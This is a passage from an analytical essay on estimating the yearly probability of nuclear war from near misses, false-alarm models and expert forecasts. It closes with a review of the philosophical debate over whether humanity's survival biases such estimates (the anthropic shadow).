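The range for first use comes from what participants said about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Hellman gave little weight to Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 and to Dillon's lack of fear, because neither man knew about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or the tactical warheads in Cuba. The range for escalation to full-scale war has even less evidence behind it. Hellman suspects that Kennedy's odds already referred to full-scale war, but added a separate step for escalation to avoid seeming alarmist.

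He calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every cause except Cuba. Leaving out other causes does lower the estimate, but his assumption about how close the crisis came to nuclear use could make it too high. With Bundy's 1% for first use, the low end would be 0.002%, a tenth of his figure.

In his later chapter, Hellman uses a simpler argument and puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He thinks 10% is too high because deterrence had lasted 66 years. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it implies that civilization would last about 1,000 years on average. At one major crisis every 66 years, the world would have to survive about 15 crises like 1962, and he doubts that it would. If each crisis had a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war would be 79%, but with Bundy's estimate of 1% it would be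 only 14%. The lower limit therefore also depends on whose estimate of the risk in 1962 the reader accepts.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gave Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates equal weight. Averaging the midpoint of Kennedy's range, 41.7%, with Bundy's 1% gives 21.3%. Lundgren then lowered the estimate to 11.5% because the Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully. That one outcome nearly halved the estimate because Lundgren had given the initial estimate the weight of only about 1.2 observations. Assuming that all the other Cold War crises combined were as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, Lundgren put the total risk from crises during the Cold War at 14.3%.

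Both authors therefore take much of their closeness value from a remark that Sorensen attributed to Kennedy after his death.

### False alarms that could have led to war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) covers a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. In the US system, officers investigate a signal from one type of sensor in a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president.

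Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. It is not known to have ever held an attack conference. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's system worked in much the same way. They also assumed that a US–Russia crisis would occur in about 2% of years, with an upper limit of 6%, and last 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, an alarm from one type of sensor might be enough to reach the leaders.

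The yearly rate of each type of alarm is multiplied by the probability that every later safeguard would fail. The sum of these products is the yearly rate of war, x. The probability of at least one war in a year is then 1 − e^(−x), which is close to x when x is small.

Some of the safeguards have never failed, so their failure rates had to be estimated from the number of times they held. For a safeguard that has held in all n cases, the average estimated failure probability is 1/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule. Barrett and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability that leaders would launch. They knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. One case without a launch gives an average launch probability of one in three. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin probably didn't open his briefcase that day, there may be no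 cases at all, and the formula would give one in two. The estimated launch probability would then rise because the incident was less alarming than first reported.

Running the model 10,000 times with different inputs gave a median probability of 0.9% a year, a mean of 2%, and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never launch outside a crisis lowers the median to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. That assumption is probably closer to the truth for the Soviet side, since Podvig's evidence is that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

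Lundgren also estimated the risk from mishaps, starting with a list of 20 compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons. Lundgren doubled the list to allow for unknown Soviet cases, added two Soviet episodes from 1983, and scored each mishap in "risk units." A mishap during a crisis counted as one unit, a mishap in calmer times as half a unit, and a false warning of a missile attack as five. The total was 100 units. Lundgren classified only one mishap as having been mistaken for an attack, the satellite alarm that Petrov reported as false.

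Lundgren began with a 10% chance per unit that a mishap would be mistaken for an attack. Finding one mistake in 100 units lowered this to 1.4%. Lundgren used personal judgment to estimate the chance that a mistake would lead to war, which ranged from 10% for a minor mishap in calm times to about 80% for the most serious false warnings. The result was a 34.9% risk of war from mishaps during the Cold War.

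Lundgren estimated the probability of nuclear war from crises and mishaps together at 44.3% over 44 years, or 1.3% a year. A broader estimate, which included the chance that a large conventional war would have broken out and turned nuclear, was 60.9%, or 2.1% a year. It also used the expected number of crises and mishaps instead of the actual number, which raised the risk from mishaps to 44.1%. When Lundgren halved or doubled all seven main inputs to the 44.3% estimate, the results ranged from 7.3% to 91.2%, or about 0.2% to 5% a year.

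### An average of estimates, and a refusal to give one

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), by Luisa Rodriguez, combines estimates from other people. It puts the risk of any nuclear war at 1.1% a year and of a US–Russia exchange at 0.38%. The second figure is the simple average of three numbers:

- 0.9%, the median from Barrett and colleagues.
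- 0.24%, from a 2015 survey in which 50 national security experts gave a median of 4.7% over 20 years.
- 0.01%, from forecasters with strong track records, who in 2018 were predicting events up to the start of 2021.

The 0.9% estimate makes up almost four-fifths of the total, so most of the average comes from a model in which the closeness of false alarms to a launch is estimated from the fact that none occurred. Without that estimate, the average would be about 0.13%. In a reply to Scoblic, a nuclear policy scholar at the think tank New America, two members of the forecasting group Samotsvety argued for a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest estimate and also comes to 0.13%. The choice of average changes the answer by a factor of three, more than most disclosures would.

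| Estimate | What it covers | Source of closeness | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2012 handout | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | Participants' opinions, adjusted for later disclosures | 0.02%–0.5% |
| Hellman's later chapter | Major nuclear war from any cause | Judgment about surviving 15 major crises | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russia war after a false alarm | No launches so far | 0.9% median, 2% mean |
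| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | Kennedy, Bundy, one mistaken alarm and the author's judgment | 1.3%, or 2.1% in the broader estimate |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russia nuclear exchange | Mostly Barrett and colleagues | 0.38% |

Most of these figures are within a factor of about three of 1%, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the estimates share sources and cover different events. For example, Lundgren's estimate covers only the Cold War, and Barrett and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks.

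Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents, more than any of the other studies, but did not estimate a probability. They sorted the ways a nuclear war could begin into 14 scenarios. Some start with a deliberate first strike and others with an attack that the attacker believes is retaliation. To estimate a probability, they would have needed to know how close each incident came to war. They note that experts disagree about this, citing Lewis and colleagues on one side and Tertrais on the other, and they thought any estimate at that stage would involve considerable guesswork. Two of the three had helped write the 2013 study, so they knew how much its result depended on judging how close incidents came to war.

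### Why a longer list may change nothing

Suppose an analyst knows of k near misses in T years and has no information about their closeness except that none of them led to war. The near-miss rate is about k/T. By Laplace's rule, surviving all k of them gives an average closeness of 1/(k + 2). The yearly risk is then:

r ≈ (k/T) × 1/(k + 2) = (1/T) × k/(k + 2)

Once k is more than a handful, k/(k + 2) is close to 1, so the risk is close to 1/T. Each newly disclosed near miss raises the estimated rate, but because it did no harm, it also lowers the estimated closeness by almost the same proportion.

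A forum reply beneath Scoblic's critique estimates the yearly probability of a nuclear detonation from a list of 16 close calls over the 69 years from 1953 to 2022. Laplace's rule gives a 17/71 chance of a close call in a given year and a 1/18 chance that a close call leads to a detonation. Multiplying them gives a yearly probability of 1.3%. The reply gets 1.4% because it uses a slightly higher value for the second probability. The next table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer lists.

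| Known near misses | Chance of one in a year | Closeness | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9/71 | 1/10 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 17/71 | 1/18 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 33/71 | 1/34 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 61/71 | 1/62 | 1.4% |

Laplace's rule, applied to 69 years without a nuclear war and no information about near misses, gives a yearly probability of 1/71, or 1.4%. The list of near misses has therefore added almost nothing to the estimate. It also makes no difference to the estimate whether the true number of near misses is ten times the known number, or whether the Okinawa launch order was real.

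Part of this effect is visible in the published estimates. Hellman's first two steps, 3/50 and 1/3, multiply to 1/50. If he had found six events that could have led to a Cuban crisis instead of three, the steps would have been 6/50 and 1/6, with the same product. When Lundgren doubled the number of Cuba-sized crises, the total risk from crises rose only from 11.5% to 14.3%. When Lundgren removed Able Archer, which had counted as three false missile warnings, the risk from mishaps fell only from 34.9% to 33.2%, because with fewer harmless mishaps on the list, the rest looked more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues also found that when they lowered the false-alarm rate in their model, the risk fell by less than the rate did, because fewer past alarms meant less evidence that the safeguards worked.

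The number of steps in the model can matter more than the number of incidents. Suppose the analyst with 16 near misses decides that each would have led to war only if an alarm had reached the president and the president had then ordered a launch. If no alarm ever reached the president, the first step has a probability of 1/18. The second has never been tested, so Laplace's rule gives it 1/2. The estimated yearly risk falls from 1.3% to 0.7% without any new evidence, and another untested step would halve it again.

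### When a disclosure does matter

The cancellation happens because the analyst started with no real knowledge of closeness. Someone who has studied the barriers may have a fairly firm estimate before looking at the survival record. Let c₀ be that estimate, and let m be its weight, measured as the number of observed cases it is worth. After k near misses without a war, closeness becomes:

c = c₀ × m/(m + k)

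Laplace's rule is the special case where c₀ is 50% and m is 2, so a few harmless near misses outweigh the initial 50%. If m is much larger than k, the survival record barely changes c, and the yearly risk rises almost in proportion to the number of near misses. The table uses the same 69 years and assumes a closeness of 1% in the last two columns.

| Known near misses | c learned only from survival | c₀ = 1%, worth 100 cases | c = 1%, known exactly |
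|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| 32 | 1.4% | 0.35% | 0.46% |

Increasing the number of near misses from 16 to 32 raises the risk by about 3% in the first case, 71% in the second and 94% in the third. Whether a new disclosure should worry us therefore depends on how we know the probability that a typical near miss leads to nuclear war.

The evidence is good for some steps. From 1977 to 1983, the US recorded 999 display conferences and six threat assessments, so about 0.6% of the initial alarms reached threat assessment. Two more threat assessments in those years would have justified raising the estimate of how often alarms reach that level. No comparable record exists for presidents deciding whether to launch, so the analyst has to estimate that step using judgment or Laplace's rule.

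Learning more about how a known incident unfolded can also matter much more than discovering another incident. In Lundgren's model, removing the 1983 satellite alarm cuts the risk from mishaps from 34.9% to 14.6%, while removing Able Archer hardly changes it. The alarm matters so much because it is the only mishap that counts as a mistake. Lundgren reasoned that Soviet procedures had produced a false attack warning and that Petrov then departed from them by reporting it as false. Podvig, who found out more about the barriers, argues that the General Staff would probably have recognized the alarm as false anyway. If he is right, it should not count as a mistake, and Lundgren's total for crises and mishaps would fall from 1.3% a year to about 0.7%.

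### Counting an event that may not have happened

An analyst can weight doubtful testimony by its probability of being true instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. If an account has a 20% chance of being true, and the event it describes would have had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear use, the account adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the expected number of catastrophes. The analyst then adds up these contributions and divides by the number of years, as in precursor analysis.

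Often the doubt is about a detail, and something dangerous happened either way. The analyst then needs two closeness values, one for each version:

weighted c = p × c(if true) + (1 − p) × c(if false)

Here p is the probability that the disputed claim is true. The next table applies this to four incidents. Hellman suggested the 25% for B-59, assuming the reports are correct. The other figures are invented for illustration.

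| Disputed claim | Chance it is true | c if true | c if false | Weighted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59's captain ordered the nuclear torpedo readied | 50% | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| Petrov alone stood between the 1983 alarm and a launch | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Crews on Okinawa received a launch order | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Yeltsin opened the briefcase during the 1995 alarm | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
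| Total | | 45.5% | 1.2% | 14.8% |

The weighted total for these four incidents averages about 0.2% a year over the 71 years since 1955. The figure would be 0.6% if we believed every witness and 0.02% if we believed none. Almost nine-tenths of the weighted total comes from B-59, so a historian who wanted to improve this estimate should look for more evidence about the submarine before turning to Okinawa.

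An estimate should include accounts that are probably false, because together they can add substantially to the total. Ten stories, each with a 20% chance of being true and a closeness of 5%, contribute 10% between them, but a rule that counted only accounts more likely true than false would exclude them all. The values of p and c should also describe the same version of a story, rather than a modest version for p and a dramatic one for c. US ships almost certainly forced a submarine with a nuclear torpedo to surface, but the captain's order is less certain, which is the reason for the 25%.

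The weighted total is only an average. If the ten doubtful stories come from ten unrelated witnesses, about two are probably true. If they all come from one author who may have invented them, either all ten are true or none are. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the analyst is much less certain how many are true.

### Old data and crowded weeks

A common objection to these estimates is that evidence from past decades is a poor guide to the present. The false-alarm figures that Barrett and colleagues used were 30 years old in 2013, because the US command that detects missile attacks stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The forum reply with the 16 close calls also suggests that a risk ten times lower than its result would not be crazy, because early warning systems used to be less reliable and operators have since learned to recognize many kinds of false alarm.

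Scoblic, by contrast, thought in 2022 that the danger had grown, citing the collapse of most US–Russian arms control agreements, new low-yield weapons, and American missile defenses that Russia fears could support a first strike. Before accounting for the war in Ukraine, Scoblic would have raised Rodriguez's estimate from 0.38% to 0.65%.

Discarding the years before 1991 does not solve the problem, because it leaves less evidence of safety. With only the 35 years since then, Laplace's rule gives 1/37, or 2.7%, about twice the figure for 69 years. An analyst who believes that the world has become safer would do better to keep the old data and say which quantity has fallen, and by how much. Lundgren did something similar for an increase in risk, assuming that from 1976 both sides were under pressure to launch before incoming missiles landed. Lundgren estimated that a crisis like Cuba would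 then have had a 37% chance of ending in nuclear war, compared with 14% in 1962.

Near misses also cluster in crises, so they are not independent. On October 27, 1962, the day that US ships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the required permission. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles. If caution in Washington and Moscow kept all three incidents from escalating, their peaceful outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

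In the survival-only calculation, this hardly matters. Treating the entire list as a single crisis gives 2/71 × 1/3, or 0.9%, instead of 1.3%. It matters much more when the analyst estimates closeness from the barriers, because the same alarm is more dangerous in a tense week. In Baum and colleagues' account, a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons rises and falls with events, and the state uses them if that inclination crosses a threshold. A false alarm that would leave a government far below the threshold on a quiet day might push it over during a crisis.

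In the model that Barrett and colleagues built, crises take up only about 0.16% of the time but produce about half of the danger. This implies that each crisis has very roughly a one-in-three chance of ending in accidental war, which seems too high and probably reflects the large launch probability that Laplace's rule gives when there are almost no cases. Lundgren cites a 1980s study by Michael Wallace and colleagues as putting the risk even higher, at about 50% for a 30-day crisis. But according to Barrett and colleagues, that study estimated the chance of a serious false alarm that officers could not resolve in time, which would put a leader under great pressure to launch. That is an estimate of λ during a crisis, and reading it as the chance of war amounts to setting c at 100%.

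Hellman responds to the problem of uneven risk by arguing that nobody knows when the next crisis will come, so an average is the best anyone can do in advance. This is reasonable for long-term planning, but a yearly average of 1% would greatly overstate the risk in most quiet months and greatly understate it in another crisis like that of October 1962.

### Forecasts since the invasion of Ukraine

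In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety estimated a 0.067% chance that a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO would kill someone within a month, or about 0.8% over a year. Scoblic got 1.25% by multiplying a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO by a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Scoblic based the 25% on personal judgment and an informal survey of nuclear experts.

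These two estimates are fairly close, but the same forecasters differed by a factor of about 15 on the risk of dying in London in the following month. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after the first nuclear weapon was used. Samotsvety put the chance that an exchange would reach London at 18%, and Scoblic put it at 65%. They also disagreed about how many well-informed people would manage to leave in time.

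By October 2022, some commentators were putting the chance of nuclear use between 10% and 25%. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* suggests that some of these figures may have been inflated to pressure policymakers. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Ukrainian forces never surrounded them, so nobody can say whether that estimate was right.

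The Carnegie Endowment ran a more systematic exercise in 2024 and published it in April 2025. Thirty-six people, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, took part in three workshops on imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis involved the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China, and began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the probability of each step from there to nuclear strikes on a US state. In one of the China scenarios, their estimates for that final outcome differed by a factor of 10²⁰. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

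Specialists and forecasters gave similar ranges of answers, so expertise did not explain the spread. The participants also disagreed about how escalation would happen. On average, each attributed 70% to 75% of the risk of all-out war to a single sequence of steps, but in every scenario the group named at least five different sequences.

### Whether anyone should give a number

Some analysts conclude that nobody should try to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Scoblic quotes James Acton as saying that he could not estimate the probability of nuclear use even to an order of magnitude, although Acton had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and believes in probabilistic forecasting generally. A writer who had organized forecasts of North Korean nuclear tests explains similar doubts in an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus. The writer thought that forecasting nuclear use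 was fundamentally different, since nuclear weapons have been used in only one war.

A Brookings essay argues that it is a mistake to attach a statistical probability to nuclear war, because the event is too rare for past frequencies to help and there is no way to decide between two people's subjective estimates. Leaders also make nuclear threats openly but often work to prevent escalation in private, so an outsider who updates on every threat will keep raising the estimate. The essay recommends identifying the routes to nuclear use and making them less attractive, without estimating their probabilities.

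The point about lopsided information is sound and also applies to near misses, since a dramatic alarm is more likely to become public than the routine check that ended it. But the recommendation is hard to follow, because a government with limited time and money has to decide which route to work on first, and so needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely. Brookings accepts claims such as "more than yesterday," which compare probabilities.

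The Carnegie Endowment argues that the estimates in its own results vary so widely because experts disagree about how escalation works, and would disagree even if nobody asked them for numbers. It advises forecasters to publish their uncertainty and avoid false precision, and leaders to ask for the range of individual estimates behind any consensus figure.

Estimates this uncertain can still be useful for comparing policies. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping each country's forces off alert half the time would lower it only to 0.5%. If leaders are ten times less likely to launch than the model assumes, all three figures are about ten times too high, but moving the submarines would still reduce the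 risk more.

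## Whether having survived biases the estimate

Laplace's rule, Lundgren's estimate and Barrett and colleagues' model all treat the absence of nuclear war as evidence that near misses were not very close to war. Some philosophers and scientists think this reasoning is biased, because a severe enough war would leave nobody to make the estimate.

The worry starts from survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that survived a selection as typical of all cases. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the example of David, who looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but David learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people at random who ate the diet, and all had lived to 100, he would have good evidence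 that the diet is healthy.

Our own history could resemble either case. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that it resembles the first. Even if planet-killing disasters were common, the only people able to look back would be those whose planets had escaped, so the survival of life on Earth for almost four billion years does not show that such disasters are rare. They write that our survival does not even seem to rule out a universe in which something sterilizes a typical region every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky. They are describing an observer-selection effect, a dependence between what happened and whether anyone exists to observe it.

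### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković (2007) put this idea into a small model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed it and named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no observer could find in their own history, because such catastrophes would have left no observers.

In the model, a catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some period, and people have a probability Q of surviving it if it does. Someone alive at the end of the period has this chance of finding the catastrophe in their past:

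chance in a survivor's past = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe (P) and the probability that people survive it (Q) are both 10%. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe strikes 100, and people survive on 10 of those. People are then left on 910 planets, and only 10 of these, or 1.1%, have the catastrophe in their past. Survivors who took 1.1% as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of about nine. Ćirković and colleagues use an example in which P is 50% and Q is 10%, so the survivors' estimate is 9.1%, too low by a factor of 5.5.

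The gap between the estimate and the true probability grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive it (Q = 0), anyone alive to check would find no such catastrophe in the record, whether P was tiny or close to 100%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates."

One possible illustration of this bias is a plot of the sizes of known impact craters against their ages. It shows no very large recent craters, and nobody could ever find one, because an impact that big would have prevented us from existing. But very large impacts are rare anyway, so a short recent period would contain few of them even without any selection. A reader who redrew the plot in the forum discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* found even less sign of the effect, with one impact in the region that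 had looked empty.

Ćirković and colleagues were mainly interested in asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They thought it was generally difficult to learn about human-made hazards from the distant past. Other writers have since applied the idea to the Cold War and suggested that we remember no nuclear war because one would have left few people alive to remember it.

### A way around the problem

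To estimate the rate of natural catastrophes despite survivorship bias, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for facts that survivors could have found to be different. One is that the other planets in the solar system still exist, which puts an upper limit on how often planets collapse into black holes.

Observing other planets can't show how often vacuum decay happens. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet without being destroyed at the same moment. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the age of the Earth. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed early, before the destruction arrived. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes happened every 1.1 billion years on average, an observer would have only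 about a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed so late. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate at no more than about one per billion years, with 99.9% confidence.

They state that this bound, which is based on Earth's age, does not cover nuclear war, because people developed the technology for it only in 1945.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas argues that nobody needs a way around the shadow, because it does not bias the estimate in the first place. On standard accounts of evidence, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. It does not matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence. His argument has three steps:

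1. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. If they were common, life would probably have ended.
2. Worlds that survive tend to have had fewer of these events than their true rate would suggest. Once we take survival as given, the record therefore points to a true rate higher than the observed one.
3. These two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the true rate.

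Thomas uses a case he calls Supervolcano to examine whether having survived biases the estimate. Each generation on Earth faces the same unknown chance of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who lives many generations after the start, checks the geological record to estimate the chance of an eruption.

Suppose that 11 generations have faced this risk, that life survives only 10% of eruptions, and that Jack finds one eruption in the record. He is comparing two possible chances of an eruption in each generation, 1 in 11 and 1 in 2.

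| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Which it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 generations | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

If a coin landed heads once in 11 flips, the result would also favor a 1-in-11 chance of heads over a 1-in-2 chance by 72 to 1. Jack can therefore treat the eruptions like coin flips and ignore that they might have killed everyone.

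Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues concentrated on the second row and neglected the first, which he compares to reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Their factor of 5.5 is correct for a survivor who already knows that the chance is 1 in 2, and who should therefore expect to find eruptions in only about 1 generation in 11. But it does not follow that a survivor who finds eruptions in 1 generation in 11 should believe that the chance is 1 in 2.

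### The dog and the Martian

A second case, Barking Dog, shows why the cancellation is exact. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. His dog, Gemma, sometimes barks when she sees heads, with a probability that Jacob knows. This time she never barks. Because Jacob has already counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence, which would have suggested few heads if he hadn't counted them. If there were k heads and Gemma stays silent at each one with probability q, the chance of complete silence is qᵏ however the coin is weighted. Similarly, once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal gives him no further evidence about how often eruptions occur.

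A defender of the shadow will object that Gemma's barking does not affect whether Jacob exists. Thomas therefore adds The Martians, in which Jill studies Earth's record from Mars, where there are no eruptions. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so the shadow does not affect her, and she should judge the chance of an eruption from the observed frequency. Jack can know everything Jill knows about the eruptions. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more probable at one eruption rate than at another, so they should give the same estimate.

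The most disputed part of this argument is the step from Jacob's case to Jill's. Fatal eruptions change how many people ever live, whereas Gemma's barking does not, and that difference affects even ordinary judgments about chance on some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Thomas accepts that the step will be controversial, but he answers that our everyday reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people exist as a result of each flip.

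If Thomas is right, using Earth's age as a workaround discards useful evidence. At 95% confidence, Tegmark and Bostrom could only limit vacuum decay to less than once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts our region's survival since the Big Bang directly and gets a limit of less than once every 4.5 billion years.

Thomas makes a similar objection to a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But the three also tried taking it as given that humans had lasted long enough to study their own past. If that took the whole 200,000 years, our survival no longer favors any rate over another. Thomas replies that lasting long enough to study the past is itself evidence of a low risk,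 so it cannot be taken as given.

### Two rules for reasoning about who we are

Philosophers who work on these problems mostly use one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their world, or from a narrower group called a reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a possible world is more likely to be ours the more observers it contains.

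SSA and SIA often disagree. For example, SSA can support the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the people who will ever live. SIA cancels that argument. In simple cases, though, both imply that there is no anthropic shadow.

Rose (2024) linked to Thomas's paper in a forum post with the same title, and Trammell replied in a comment with a small example. A world is equally likely to be dangerous or safer. A dangerous world has a 50% chance of ending after its first year, and a safer one has a 10% chance. Either kind lasts at most two years, and one observer lives in each year. Suppose you find yourself in the second year.

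Under SSA, a random observer has a 25% chance of being in the second year if the world is dangerous, because that world has a 50% chance of lasting that long and half of its observers would then live in that year. In the safer world the chance is 45%. SIA instead uses the expected number of second-year observers, which is 0.5 in the dangerous world and 0.9 in the safer one. Both methods favor the safer world by 1.8 to 1, so the probability of the dangerous world falls from 50% to 36%. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning without either assumption gives the same answer.

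*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) shows what can go wrong when people refuse to learn from survival. Someone playing Russian roulette picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and can keep the gun or switch for a second round. Players who plan to keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds. Those who plan to switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees one shot from the dangerous gun. Yet a player who treated surviving the first round as no evidence about the gun would see no reason to prefer keeping it.

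A commenter, Jonas Moss, defended the view that the player learns nothing, but later withdrew the argument. Under Rose's post, Will Howard proposed a game in which survivors seemed to do better by ignoring their own record, but then simulated it and concluded that Thomas was right.

### The best defense

A theory can still make the anthropic shadow real, but Crisford found that it needs two assumptions. The first is that the universe contains so many inhabited planets that somebody reaches our stage of history however high the risk is. The second is that we should reason as if we were picked at random only from observers at that stage, excluding everyone who lived earlier. In Trammell's example, everyone in such a group has survived the first year whether the planets are dangerous or safer, so survival is no evidence of how dangerous they are.

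The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting under Rose's post, thought this version might be no stranger than other puzzles about observers. Crisford finds it arbitrary, since it is hard to say which aliens are at the same stage of history as us, and the shadow largely disappears if the group is wider. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, applied SSA to all the observers on two planets and got a 38.5% probability of the dangerous case, close to the 36% from ordinary reasoning. Crisford also points out that in the book *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2010 paper, rejects the doomsday argument because it depends too heavily on the choice of group.

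The defense is also weak for nuclear war because it works only if all the planets face the same level of risk. Finnveden notes that SSA and SIA agree again if the universe contains both dangerous and safer planets. With such a mixture, surviving is a reason to think one's own planet is safer, even within the narrow group. If half the planets were dangerous and half were safer, 64% of the people alive in the second year would be on the safer ones. The laws of physics are presumably the same everywhere, so the defense has some force for vacuum decay. But how close a nuclear near miss came to war depended on particular switches, officers and procedures on Earth, and there is no reason to think that other planets have the same ones.

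Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow differently, by suggesting that most inhabited planets may have started out dangerous. If 10,000 planets each had a 1% chance of surviving and another 10 were completely safe, about 100 dangerous planets and 10 safe ones would be left, so a survivor would probably be on a dangerous one. That conclusion is correct, but survival still counts fully as evidence and lowers the odds that the planet is dangerous from 1,000:1 to 10:1. The survivor should remain worried because dangerous planets were so common at the start.

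In *datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months, comes to no harm and declares the hobby safe. A friend might answer, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." Dynomight thinks the friend really means that a few months of luck are not enough to outweigh the strong reasons to expect danger. Many people who say that survival proves nothing may mean the same thing. On this view, 62 years without a nuclear war should lower our estimate of the yearly risk, but only modestly.

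### What survival adds about closeness

The dispute affects estimates from near misses mainly through closeness, c, because the absence of a war is one of the few pieces of evidence about c. Suppose there have been 20 near misses, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that each had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war or that each had a 1% chance. The chance of escaping all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, in the first case and 0.99²⁰, or 82%, in the second. If the analyst may count survival as evidence, it favors the 1% figure by 6.7 to 1.

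Someone who agrees with Thomas multiplies the odds that closeness was 1% by 6.7. This raises its probability from 50% to 87% and lowers average closeness from 5.5% to 2.2%. With a near-miss rate of 0.25 a year, the yearly risk is then about 0.5%. Someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow leaves the odds unchanged, because every observer would find that they had survived. Average closeness stays at 5.5%, and the yearly risk is 1.4%.

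The gap widens if historians find more near misses. The next table shows how the estimated yearly risk would change if they found 20 more in the same 80 years.

| Treatment of survival | 20 near misses | 40 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as evidence | 0.54% | 0.60% |
| Ignored | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Adding near misses to the list barely changes the estimated risk when the analyst treats surviving them as evidence that each was less dangerous. If survival is not evidence, doubling the number of known near misses doubles the estimated risk. People who accept the anthropic shadow argument, which discounts survival because no one would be left to observe the alternative, should therefore be much more alarmed than its critics when a government releases records of more near misses.

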